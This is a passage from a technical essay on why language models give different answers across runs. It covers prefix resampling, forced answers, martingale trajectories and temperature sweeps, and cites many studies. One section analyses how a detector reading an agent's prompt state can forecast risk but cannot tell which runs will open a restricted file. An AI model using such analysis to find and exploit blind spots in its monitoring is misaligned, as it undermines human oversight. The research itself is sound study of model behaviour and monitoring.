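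The rounding differences depend on how many other requests the server is handling, which has nothing to do with the question. If they did tip a run towards B, the answer would still be a matter of chance, determined by the server's traffic instead of the random number generator. The second step of the argument therefore needs a small correction, because runs can differ through rounding as well as through token draws. The conclusion still holds, since neither is a decision that the model reached by reading the prompt.

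These measurements concern the next token, not the final answer. To check whether rounding causes the 70/30 split, an experimenter can sample at the usual temperature using 32-bit arithmetic or batch-independent software. If the split remains, rounding did not cause it.

### The triviality objection

A more serious complaint is that the view cannot be false, and so may be uninformative. For any model that samples its output, the weights, the prompt and the settings fix the probability of every possible trace, and therefore the answer distribution, before the reasoning begins.

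A model might be unable to multiply two six-digit numbers without writing, but get the right product 98 percent of the time by doing long multiplication in its trace. Before the first token, its answer distribution gives the correct product a probability of 98 percent. Yet the product need not be anywhere in the prompt state, and the model finds it through the written working. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the distribution that the answer was settled in advance and that the working played no part in producing it.

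The objection succeeds against the weak version of the view, which says only that the prompt, the weights and the settings determine the probabilities. No experiment could refute or is needed to support that claim. Shanahan and colleagues stay close to this version, since they take no stance on whether a model explicitly represents the alternatives it keeps open. The weak version still rules out a private choice that varies from run to run, but it can't support any claim about what the trace does.

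In the represented sense, the probabilities can also be read from the prompt state. This can be false, and a probe that predicts answers well is not enough to test it. Suppose a probe trained on one run per prompt outputs 0.7 for answer A on each of ten prompts. With only one run per prompt, we can't tell whether the model answers A in 70 percent of runs on every prompt, or always answers A on seven prompts and always answers B on three, with the probe unable to tell which are which.

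To show that the probabilities are settled in the represented sense, researchers therefore have to run each prompt many times and test whether a probe predicts the measured share of each answer on prompts it has not seen. Researchers who train probes on success rates attempt something close to this. The probes in the yes/no and tool-call studies were trained on single runs, so their high scores do not establish that the model represents the probabilities.

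Each of Huang and colleagues' number-guessing questions had a definite chance of a yes, so the weak sense held throughout. But if the models had stored one distribution over the numbers and used it for every question, those chances would have summed to about 1. For most models, the sum was far from 1. A stored distribution might still have existed without determining the yes/no answers, for instance if a strong habit of answering "no" outweighed it. Either way, a definite chance for each question clearly doesn't guarantee that a single distribution underlies them all.

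In the governing sense, which is the strongest, the probabilities are settled if the content of the reasoning does not change them. Sampling during the trace may still determine which answer the model gives, but the considerations written there do not make either answer more likely overall. The multiplying model's probabilities are not settled in this sense, because its success rate would collapse without the working. Those of a model deciding whether to interview a job candidate might be, if it said yes equally often whatever its traces discussed.

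Reading the answer probabilities from the model's state after the prompt would not show that they are settled before the reasoning, since that state could encode a good forecast of where the reasoning will lead. Testing this view requires altering or removing the reasoning and measuring the probabilities again over many runs.

### Where the two accounts part

In its weak sense, the settled-answer account is a special case of the settled-distribution account in which the settled answer a* has probability 1 − e, where e is the slip rate. When e is 0.01, the difference between the accounts hardly matters. On both, the prompt state should point to a* and one run in a hundred should end in a different answer.

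Entropy gives a way to measure how much the prompt leaves open. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. A 99/1 split has about 0.08 bits, a 95/5 split about 0.29 and a 70/30 split about 0.88. So even at 70/30, where one answer is more than twice as likely as the other, the random draws still supply most of the information in a fair coin toss.

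The two accounts make different predictions about a pair of prompts whose sampled answers favour A, one by 95/5 and the other by 70/30. If the prompt state holds only a settled answer, a probe should be able to decode A from both states but need not find anything that tracks the difference in odds. If the prompt state represents the odds, the two states should differ in a way that predicts the shares. The accounts also differ on the runs that end in B. On the settled-answer account, each of these runs contains a point where the reasoning turned away from A, whereas if only the odds are settled, a B run can be as orderly as an A run and contain nothing to correct.

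### What a detector can forecast

In the earlier example, an agent opens a restricted file in 30 of 100 runs on one prompt. A detector that reads the prompt state receives the same input in every run, so it must give the same score each time. It either flags all 100 runs, 70 of them falsely, or flags none and misses all 30 in which the agent opens the file. Its AUC within this prompt is exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, and neither more training data nor a better probe can improve it.

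The same detector can have a high AUC across prompts. Suppose half the prompts lead to the bad action in 2 percent of runs and the other half in 90 percent, and the detector tells the two groups apart perfectly. Its AUC over all runs is then about 0.94, even though it cannot predict which runs on any given prompt will go wrong. A high AUC over many prompts, like those in the tool-call study, could therefore come from a detector that only picks up how likely the bad action is on each prompt.

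Knowing the probabilities is still useful, and even a small chance of a bad run matters when an agent runs often. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad run in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

Any such forecast also depends on the sampling settings, which the activations do not contain. Shkolnikov gave the two models an equipment log, asked yes/no questions about it and measured which answer each model preferred before sampling. In most cases the settings made it impossible to sample the false answer. It could still be sampled in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five responses sampled from those states was false. Stricter settings could have prevented these false answers too. A detector calibrated at one temperature may therefore misestimate the risk at another.

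Some of the false answers came from states in which the model gave the true answer a higher probability. A detector looking for a preference for falsehood would have correctly found none in those states and passed them as safe. To catch the false answers, it would have had to examine later states. Once different tokens have been sampled, the states of different runs differ, and a detector can begin to tell them apart.

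## The view that the answer is settled during the reasoning

On the third account, runs give different answers because their reasoning traces reach different conclusions. For example, one trace may leave out an exception that another includes.

The argument for this account starts with tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, like the six-digit multiplication in the previous section. On these tasks, the trace has to produce the answer. Sampling makes the traces differ, so some of them will produce different answers, and this is enough to explain the spread.

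All three accounts predict that traces ending in A will argue for A and traces ending in B will argue for B, so finding this pattern isn't enough to support the view that the answer is settled during the reasoning. The other two accounts predict it because a model tends to build on what it has already written, whether that is a mistake or an arbitrary opening. The accounts differ on when the outcome becomes predictable, which researchers can measure.

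### The odds along one trace

The measuring tool is prefix resampling, repeated at many points along one trace. For a cut after k tokens, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues write the answer distribution as

p_k(a) = p(a | q, c_1 … c_k)

where q is the prompt and c_1 … c_k are the first k tokens of the trace. At k = 0 there is no reasoning yet, so p_0 is the answer distribution for the prompt. At k = K the trace is complete. The sequence p_0, p_1, …, p_K is the trajectory of that trace.

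The table gives invented probabilities of answer A for three profiles. Where it lists two values, some traces have one and the rest have the other.

| Profile | After the prompt | After the first sentences | Three-quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided from the start | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Early draw | 0.60 | 0.97 or 0.05 | 0.97 or 0.05 |
| Mixed until late | 0.60 | 0.65 or 0.55 | 0.70 or 0.50 |

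If the prompt already settles the answer, the profile should be one-sided, apart from the rare trace that slips to the other answer. In an early draw, the prompt leaves both answers open, the model picks one in the first sentences, and the rest of the text follows that choice. If the model works out the answer as it writes, the profile should stay mixed until late in the trace.

A profile doesn't prove the matching account. The multiplying model's trajectory would start at 0.98 and stay high even though the product comes from the written working, because resampling measures where the reasoning will probably lead, and reliable reasoning usually leads to the same answer. The late profile is ambiguous too, because an answer can arrive late without the reasoning having worked it out. For example, a trace might list points on both sides without favouring either, then end with a conclusion sampled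 at even odds.

A prompt with a 70/30 split can't have a strictly one-sided profile, since p_0 is 0.70 by definition. On the settled-answer view, the slips must appear later in the prompt's trajectories.

### Why the average stays flat

Trajectories obey a rule that makes one common inference invalid. As in the earlier bound on unlikely tokens, the present chance of answer a is the average of its chances after each possible next token v:

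p_k(a) = Σ_v p(v | q, c_1 … c_k) · p(a | q, c_1 … c_k, v)

The first factor is the chance that the software draws v. The second is the value that p_{k+1}(a) will take if it does. So the right-hand side is the expected value of the next distribution, and

E[p_{k+1}(a) | q, c_1 … c_k] = p_k(a)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A single trajectory can rise or fall at any step, but the next value, averaged over the model's own continuations, equals the present one. The average over all traces therefore stays at p_0 throughout.

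A constant average trajectory is no evidence that the odds were settled before the reasoning began. If the average over 1,000 runs is a flat line at 0.60, the reasoning may have changed nothing, but the line would be just as flat if the model worked out the answer in the last paragraph of every trace. The useful information is in how far the individual trajectories move away from the average, and when.

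The rule requires the trace and its continuations to come from the same sampling settings. If the trace uses the top-scoring token at every step while the continuations are sampled randomly, the average can drift.

The same property is also used as a standard for rational belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, point out that an ideal reasoner's present belief should not predict the direction in which that belief will change. They had a second model rate the belief expressed at the beginning and end of a piece of reasoning, then fitted a straight line using the starting belief to predict the change. Across forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, they found that beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. This doesn't conflict with the rule above, because only the share of continuations that end in A has to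 be a martingale, and they measured how confident the text sounds.

### How much the first sentence resolves

Suppose p_0 is 0.6, and the first sentence moves it to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. These average 0.6, as the rule requires. A run scores 1 if it ends in A and 0 if it ends in B. Before the first sentence, the variance of that score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The first sentence moves the probability from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3, which resolves 0.3² = 0.09 of the variance. The remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in one case and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the other, an average of 0.15. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24, so the first sentence resolves three-eighths of it.

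This is a case of the law of total variance. For a score Y and any earlier stage Z of the trace,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|Z]) + E[Var(Y|Z)]

The first term is the part that Z explains, and the second is the part that remains once Z is known. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) take Z to be a representation of the whole reasoning chain. They split the variation in whether a model is correct into variation between chains and variation that remains once the chain is fixed.

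Because the trajectory is a martingale, the split extends to every step:

p_0(1 − p_0) = Σ_k E[(p_{k+1} − p_k)²] + E[p_K(1 − p_K)]

Each squared step is the variance resolved at that point, and the last term is the variance that remains after the trace is finished. In the table above, the first sentences resolve about 85 percent of the variance in the early-draw profile and about 1 percent in the late profile. The earlier slip model, with 30 places in the trace where a slip is equally likely, would resolve about 45 percent by halfway and the rest afterward.

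Estimating these shares takes a lot of sampling. With 16 continuations per cut, an estimate near 0.5 has an error variance of about 0.016, and the difference between two such estimates has twice that variance. Over 15 steps, the noise alone adds up to about 0.47, although the true total for a two-way answer cannot exceed 0.25. An experimenter who doesn't subtract this noise will mistake it for decisive moments throughout the reasoning.

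Selecting runs by their final answer can also mislead. In the worked example, three-quarters of the runs that end in A have a 0.9 probability of A after the first sentence. The average probability of A across all runs that end in A rises from 0.6 to 0.75 after that sentence and eventually to 1, while the average for runs that end in B falls. Any study that tracks each run's probability of its own final answer will therefore find growing confidence on average, whatever the mechanism.

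### What resampling finds

The Robin Tunney example came from a larger experiment in which Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. For each question, they generated one response at temperature zero. At every position in that response, they sampled 30 continuations from each token with a probability of at least 5 percent. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the answer distribution.

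It found at least one change in 63 percent of responses on a task of joining the last letters of four names, 43 percent on MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exam questions), 27 percent on grade-school maths and none on a coin-flip puzzle. Most responses without a change showed the one-sided profile, with GPT-3.5 confident in a single answer throughout. The changes often came well into the text, with most near the middle on the maths problems and many close to the end on MMLU.

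Late changes in the likely final answer don't always come from reasoning. In one physics question, the odds of different final answers stayed mixed for most of the response, then collapsed when the model wrote "9.8", even though the equation in the previous sentence came to 8.9, the right answer. The model had given 9 a probability of 54 percent as the first digit and 8 a probability of 29 percent. In a maths problem, the likeliest final answer depended on whether "weekly consumption" was followed by an opening parenthesis or the word "by". A parenthesis gives no reason to prefer an answer, so this change looks much more like the result of random sampling than of reasoning.

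Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan a reply to some degree before speaking, while language models may decide as they write. The forks support the claim about models for questions where forks occur. With 30 samples per branch, though, some apparent jumps could be noise.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked this by sampling far more. It used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The first model's text was cut at every token and the second's at every sentence, with 200 continuations sampled per branch, or 1,000 for two of the questions. The disagreement between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise would.

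With the noise reduced, most of each curve was flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp jumps between the flat stretches. So the small wobbles in earlier curves were mostly noise, but some of the forks were real. This pattern fits a few decisive draws or a few decisive steps of reasoning. It doesn't fit a slip model in which many places have a similar small risk, because the curves would then climb steadily in runs that avoid slipping. However, the curves follow temperature-zero responses, so they show where the odds could change on one path, not how often sampled runs take each branch.

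Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled traces from sixteen open-weight models on four sets of maths and science questions, at a temperature of 0.7. In their terms, a trace commits at the first point after which one answer's probability stays at 0.8 or above until the end. They also labelled a trace a "rescue" if the correct answer was not leading at first but led by the end, and an "escape" if it led at first and then lost the lead. A rescue is hard to explain if the answer was settled at the start. An escape could be the result of a slip or of bad reasoning.

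The timing of commitment varied more within a single model and task (standard deviation 0.32 of the trace's length) than between models (0.16) or between tasks (0.07). All three profiles therefore probably occur in the same model on the same kind of question. But the researchers sampled only one trace per question, so these figures don't measure how much of the variation would appear across runs of one prompt.

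Their measured commitment times are also probably too late. If the true probability of an answer stays at 0.9, an estimate from 16 continuations will fall below 0.8 about 7 percent of the time. Over ten later cuts, the chance of at least one such dip is about 50 percent, and each dip delays the measured commitment.

As expected, raising the temperature kept more answers in contention, made their probabilities fluctuate more and delayed commitment on average. This does not by itself show that the model settles on an answer later, because the continuations also vary more at a higher temperature, so even identical text yields a less certain forecast. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could generate traces at both temperatures and sample all the continuations at a single temperature.

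### What forced answers add

Forcing an answer, unlike resampling, measures what the model can answer with the text it has so far. The experimenter stops the reasoning at some point and asks for the answer at once. The average of forced answers doesn't have to stay constant as the reasoning proceeds. For the multiplying model, forced answers would be wrong until the working was nearly complete, while the resampled probability of the right product would be 0.98 from the start. Together, these results would be good evidence that the model uses the trace to compute the product.

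*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when the model was forced to answer after the first reasoning step, it correctly answered fewer than 4 percent of the problems it eventually got right. Accuracy rose over the later steps.

Other results seem to show the opposite. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled three traces per problem from four reasoning models on two sets of maths problems. They looked for the shortest opening section of a trace after which the model answered correctly when forced to answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median length of this section was one step, although the traces averaged between 5 and 62 steps.

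That could be an early draw, but the study's design can't show it. Zhai and colleagues start counting at the first step, so they don't test whether the model could have answered from the prompt alone. If it could, the profile would be one-sided from the start, and the first step would not have settled the answer. They also include only correct traces, which leaves out the minority answers that an account of spread has to explain. The pattern weakens on harder problems. For the smallest model, the share of steps that could be cut from the end fell from 73 percent on the easiest level of competition problems to 46 percent on the hardest.

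In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, then made the model answer after each sentence of the remaining traces. One sentence usually accounted for most of the change in confidence. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

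The position of that sentence depended mainly on the model. It came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b position is clearly too late for an early draw. Gemma 4's answer may not be an early draw either, since a fifth of a long trace can hold a complete solution. One would also expect a sudden rise in forced answers when a calculation reaches its result, so the sharpness of the change doesn't show that the answer was drawn at random.

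Some traces passed through confident wrong guesses before settling on an answer. For gpt-oss-20b on the maths problems, different traces of the same problem tended to share these guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This could support the view that the prompt fixes a set of candidate answers, but the guesses may instead be intermediate results that any correct solution has to pass through.

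### Easy and hard questions

The apparent conflict between early and late results comes partly from differences in the questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in three ways as each trace progressed. A probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations, the model itself was forced to answer, and a separate language model read the text so far and named the answer if the text had indicated one.

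On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the reader could tell from the text what the answer would be. On the graduate-level questions, all three measures started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by subtracting the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises from the rate at which the reader's does. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

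In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the recall questions, the probe gave one answer at least 90 percent confidence throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed. These traces fit the one-sided profile, while the graduate-level questions show the late profile.

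The probe's early confidence can also be in an answer the model later abandons. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90 percent for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers. The run would have given the Python 2 answer if it had ended before that step, and something written in the trace plainly caused the change.

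Recall questions are a poor guide to a 70/30 split. If the probe's 90 percent confidence is well calibrated, as Boppana and colleagues found it roughly is, repeated runs on those questions would rarely disagree. Disagreement has to come mostly from the other questions, where the odds start out mixed.

Timing can differ even between two simple arithmetic tasks. Using the log-odds threshold of 2 described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's preference became stable a little over halfway to the verdict when judging whether the sum of four numbers was even. When judging whether one pair of numbers added up to more than another, its preference became stable after only five or six tokens. The model was right every time on the first task but only 84 percent of the time on the second. A plausible explanation is that the model can guess the result of a comparison without calculating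 the sums, but has to calculate a sum's parity.

Qwen3-4B wrote all of these responses at temperature zero, so continuing one would just reproduce its ending. The log-odds measure avoids that problem, but it can't distinguish an early draw from a settled answer, because the software makes no random draws at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues leave sampled responses to future work.

### When the same point leads to different answers

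*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) combines forced answers with resampling. In traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the experiment identified the first checkpoint within 2,048 tokens at which the forced answer was correct. The model then generated four continuations from each of these 379 checkpoints. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

The exceptions are more useful for explaining spread. Twelve of the original traces had a correct answer at the checkpoint but ended with a wrong one. New continuations from those twelve points kept the correct answer 48 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for all the others. An earlier comparison with eight continuations per point gave nearly the same figures, 50 and 98 percent. If the answer had been settled at those twelve points and lost only through bad luck afterward, new continuations should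 have done about as well there as elsewhere.

So most of these traces had reached a point where the forced answer was correct but the final answer was still about as likely to be wrong as right, which means they had not lost a secure answer. The result covers only twelve points, and it concerns the odds partway through a trace, not in the prompt state. Still, it directly compares rare slips with unsettled odds, and it favours unsettled odds.

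### Early draws

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how much the opening of a trace determines. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, using Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They defined the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively" and forced an answer after it. For each model, they then dropped the problems it always or never solved, which left 38 for the DeepSeek-based model and 37 for Qwen3-8B.

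For the DeepSeek-based model, final accuracy was 40 percent lower when the forced answer after the first step was wrong. The correlation between being right after the first step and being right at the end was 0.60, so the first step accounts for about 36 percent of the variance in final correctness, close to the three-eighths in the worked example. Part of this association comes from pooling easy and hard problems, since an easy problem raises accuracy at both points. But within each of three bands of difficulty, final accuracy was still 33 to 43 percent lower when the first forced answer was wrong.

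In a second test, Liao and colleagues started traces with a nearly complete correct solution, and in some of them changed the number it reached. The model's accuracy fell from 94.8 to 28.5 percent, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71.4 to 37.0. Early text is clearly hard to overcome. Whether this is an early draw depends on what the first step contains. A model can work through a whole method before it writes "Alternatively", in which case it reasoned its way to an answer early and then mostly kept it.

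Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, present a formal model of the early draw, called hypothesis lock-in. In this model, a language model first samples a hypothesis h_0 from p(h|q), the distribution over hypotheses given the prompt. It then samples each token of the trace given the prompt, h_0 and the text so far, so tokens that agree with h_0 are more likely. Real language models don't sample h_0 as a separate step, and Hiremath and Hiremath say that the first few tokens serve the same function.

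Hiremath and Hiremath's data barely test the idea that a model's first hypothesis fixes its answer. They had only 47 trick questions and 574 usable responses, and most of the results come from one small model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73 percent with a short allowance for reasoning and 65 percent with a medium one, but longer reasoning would not change accuracy if the first hypothesis fixed the answer completely. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models can revise their first hypothesis.

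If a sentence sampled early in the trace largely determines the answer, that fits the settled-distribution account better than it fits either the view that reasoning settles the answer or the settled-answer view. This holds even though the sentence is part of the reasoning and most of the text comes after it. Suppose 30 percent of runs begin with a sentence that leans towards B, and nearly all of them end in B. All the runs start from the same prompt state, which gave the B opening a substantial chance. The probability of A was therefore at most about 70 percent before that sentence, so the answer was not already settled as A.

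The B opening is an ordinary result of sampling from a 70/30 distribution, so calling it a slip would stretch the word. Resampling from the second sentence of such a trace will also keep giving B, without the late reversals that slips should produce.

Whether the answer is drawn early or settled during the reasoning depends on what the opening sentence of the trace does. If that sentence only names an answer, or uses a phrase that happens to lead to one, the model has not yet reasoned, and the prompt alone has set the odds of each answer. If it picks a method or an interpretation of the question, the model has begun to reason, and the answer may depend on where that choice leads. The odds can change over the trace in the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the content of the trace and measuring the odds again.

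## What answer counts, temperature and replayed randomness can show

An experimenter who can only send prompts and read answers can run the prompt more often, change the temperature, reword the question, or replay the same random numbers on a changed prompt. Most of these tests help locate where runs diverge, which is a separate question from whether the answer was settled beforehand. Counting answers does not help with the second question.

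### Equal likelihoods

Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.7 on some prompt, either as a settled answer with a 30 percent slip rate or as one side of a settled 70/30 distribution. In both cases, the probability of getting A in exactly k of n runs is

L = C(n, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which the answers could come. The two accounts give 70 answers of A in 100 runs the same probability, and likewise 50, or 95, or any other number. So the counts never favour one over the other. Someone who begins by thinking the settled-answer account twice as likely should think exactly the same after a million runs. The order of the answers adds nothing, since the runs are independent. The third account fits equally well, with 70 percent of traces reasoning their way to A.

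Statisticians call accounts like these non-identifiable from the data in question, so telling them apart requires different data. If separate evidence showed that this model slips in at most 10 percent of runs, a count of 70 would be very strong evidence against the settled-answer account, because a slip rate of 0.3 makes that count almost five million times as probable as a slip rate of 0.1 does. But that conclusion would depend on the separate evidence, because the counts alone can't establish the 10 percent limit.

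Even on open-ended questions, the spread of wrong answers doesn't reliably distinguish slips from a settled distribution. Slips might scatter over many wrong answers, but a common arithmetic mistake produces the same wrong total every time. A settled distribution might put its 30 percent on a single rival answer, but it can also be spread thinly over dozens.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Counts do measure the answer distribution, and every test below depends on measuring it well. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share p estimated from n runs is

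margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.7 and n = 100, this gives the nine-point margin mentioned earlier. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, so if the share could have any value, a five-point margin takes about 385 runs and a one-point margin about 9,600.

A sample of 100 runs may not even show which answer is more likely. If 46 of the runs on a résumé prompt end in "yes", the true share of "yes" answers could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 56 percent, so a supporter of the settled-answer account couldn't say which answer the model had settled on.

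Comparing two conditions takes more runs, because both estimates have sampling error. With 100 runs each and shares near 70 percent, the margin of error on the difference is almost 13 points. If the share rises from 70 to 78 percent after a change in wording, the rise could easily be due to chance.

Economists have the same difficulty with people, who often choose differently when they face the same choice again, so they have varied how the choice is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries. When three repetitions of a question were far apart and unannounced, 90 percent of the students varied their answer on at least one question. When the repetitions came in a row and the students knew it, 71 percent still did, almost always on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. And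 29 percent paid a small fee at least once to have a coin flip decide. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate, though they acknowledge that this assumes a person's tastes don't shift between consecutive questions. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. The comparison with models is limited because a student can remember an earlier answer and hedge against it, whereas separate runs of a model share no memory and can't hedge in this way.

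### When the runs agree

Reliable reasoning also makes runs agree, as in the earlier example of six-digit multiplication, so agreement does not prove that the answer was settled in advance.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses temperature zero and tracks at what point in a trace the correct answer becomes readable in a model's activations. To check whether their findings held beyond temperature zero, Li, Yang and colleagues also tested two combinations of model and task at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with 60 questions each and three runs per question. In one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a graph-planning task called ProsQA, the model gave the same answer in all three runs on 93 percent of questions. The paper describes this as "reinforcing" the view that the model commits to its answer before the trace ends. The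 93 percent doesn't support that claim, or the stronger claim that the model commits before the trace begins.

This is because accuracy across these runs was 97.2 percent, so only five of the 180 answers were wrong. Even if each wrong answer fell on a different question, 55 of the 60 questions, or 92 percent, would have had three matching answers. Any mechanism with that accuracy would have produced nearly the same agreement. Li and colleagues also report that accuracy on ProsQA is near zero when models answer without reasoning and above 94 percent when they reason, so the model evidently needs the trace on this task despite the high agreement. Their readings from inside the model are better evidence about timing.

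In the other combination, Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths, the model was 60 percent accurate and gave the same answer in all three runs on 75 percent of questions. If every question had the same 60 percent chance of a right answer, three runs would agree at most 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). The model must therefore have been consistently right on some questions and consistently wrong on others. All three accounts are compatible with questions differing in this way.

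Three runs are also too few to show that a model always gives the same answer to a prompt. If its answers split 70/30, three runs will all match 37 percent of the time. If they split 90/10, three runs will match 73 percent of the time. It takes 59 matching runs to be 95 percent confident that all other answers have a combined share below 5 percent.

### What lowering the temperature does

Reducing sampling noise usually shrinks the spread of answers. If slips come from that noise, it seems that reducing it should remove them and reveal the settled answer. But the spread should also shrink if the model has a settled distribution instead.

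In the simplest version of that account, the model draws its answer at one token with two options. As the first section showed, the odds between two tokens are exp(gap/T), so changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 1, a split of 70 to 30 gives odds of 2.33 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 2.33², or 5.44 to 1, a split of 84.5 to 15.5. At T = 0.2 they become 2.33⁵, or about 69 to 1, a split of 98.6 to 1.4. Lowering the temperature therefore nearly eliminates the minority answer, even though that answer was not a slip.

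The table compares this with the earlier slip model, in which a trace has 30 places where an unlucky draw can ruin it. For simplicity, each place has two possible tokens, and the bad one has a probability of 1.2 percent at T = 1.

| Temperature | Share of A, one draw between two tokens | Share of A, 30 chances of a rare slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 69.6% |
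| 1.25 | 66.3% | 42.0% |

Both columns fall as the temperature rises, but the second falls much faster because temperature changes the probability of a rare token far more than that of a near-even one. A careful temperature sweep could therefore distinguish one near-even draw from many rare ones. It wouldn't necessarily distinguish a settled answer from a settled answer distribution, because a settled answer could have a single weak point where the model slips 30 percent of the time, and its curve would match the first column exactly. The most common answer isn't a safe guide to the settled one either. In the second column, the answer that was settled by construction loses its majority at a temperature of 1.25.

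Any such sweep should switch off the rules that remove unlikely tokens. According to *DoubtLess*, samplers usually apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. In the one-draw example, A's probability rises above 95 percent once the temperature falls below about 0.29. A top-p of 0.95 then removes B, and the split jumps from 95/5 to 100/0. This would look as if the model had suddenly settled on A.

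Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the spread. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each system 30 times per benchmark and, on a subset, compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much from run to run at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases they varied more at zero. They conclude that token sampling alone doesn't explain this variation, and list batching, other features of the provider's infrastructure and randomness in the reasoning strategies as possible causes. A benchmark score is a total over many questions, so these results don't measure the spread on any one prompt. But *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a model answering at temperature zero through a provider's interface, with no written reasoning, could still give different answers.

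### When temperature zero picks the minority answer

A worse problem is that real traces branch, so the answer at temperature zero may not be the most common answer at a temperature of 1. Suppose a trace can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first opening always leads to A and the other two always lead to B. At a temperature of 1, the model answers B in 60 percent of runs. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely opening, which is the first, so the answer is always A.

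Several paths can lead to the same answer, so the most likely path may not end in the most likely answer. Greedy decoding never adds the probabilities of those paths together, so the temperature-zero answer may differ from the majority answer. Here, the model had not in any sense settled on A, since it had a 60 percent chance of answering B.

Lowering the temperature gradually shows what happens in between. A's share is r/(r + 2), where r = (0.4/0.3)^(1/T):

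| Temperature | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

As the temperature falls, the spread of answers grows until they are evenly split at about 0.42, then shrinks. An experimenter who tried only temperatures of 1 and 0.5 would conclude that lowering the temperature makes this model's answer less settled.

Li and colleagues may have found a case of this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 85 percent of 40 object-tracking puzzles right at temperature zero. When they sampled three responses per puzzle at temperature 0.7 and took the majority answer, accuracy fell to 27.5 percent. They take this as a sign that the model's reasoning is fragile under random disturbance. If so, the temperature-zero answer often wasn't the one that sampled runs favoured. A fall that large could also come from responses that ran too long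 or that the software failed to parse, so the answers themselves would need checking.

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that models solve easy problems at any temperature but solve different hard problems at different temperatures. This suggests that temperature also changes what reasoning the model writes. If it only flattened a single draw between two fixed answers, raising it would always make the rarer answer easier to find and would leave the more common one above 50 percent. With enough samples, the model would then solve every problem at a high temperature that it solved at a low one, but it apparently doesn't.

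### Separate temperatures for the trace and the answer

Changing the temperature for a whole run affects both which traces the model writes and how it picks an answer at the end of each one. The software can separate these effects by switching temperature at the marker that closes the reasoning. An experimenter would then compare three conditions. The first samples both the trace and the answer at the usual temperature. The second samples the trace but takes the top-scoring answer. The third reuses one fixed trace and samples only the answer.

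The table gives the expected split between A and B for three invented prompts, each of which splits 70/30 under ordinary sampling. The mixed case comes from the first section, where 60 percent of traces lead to A with probability 0.95 and the other 40 percent lead to A with probability 0.325.

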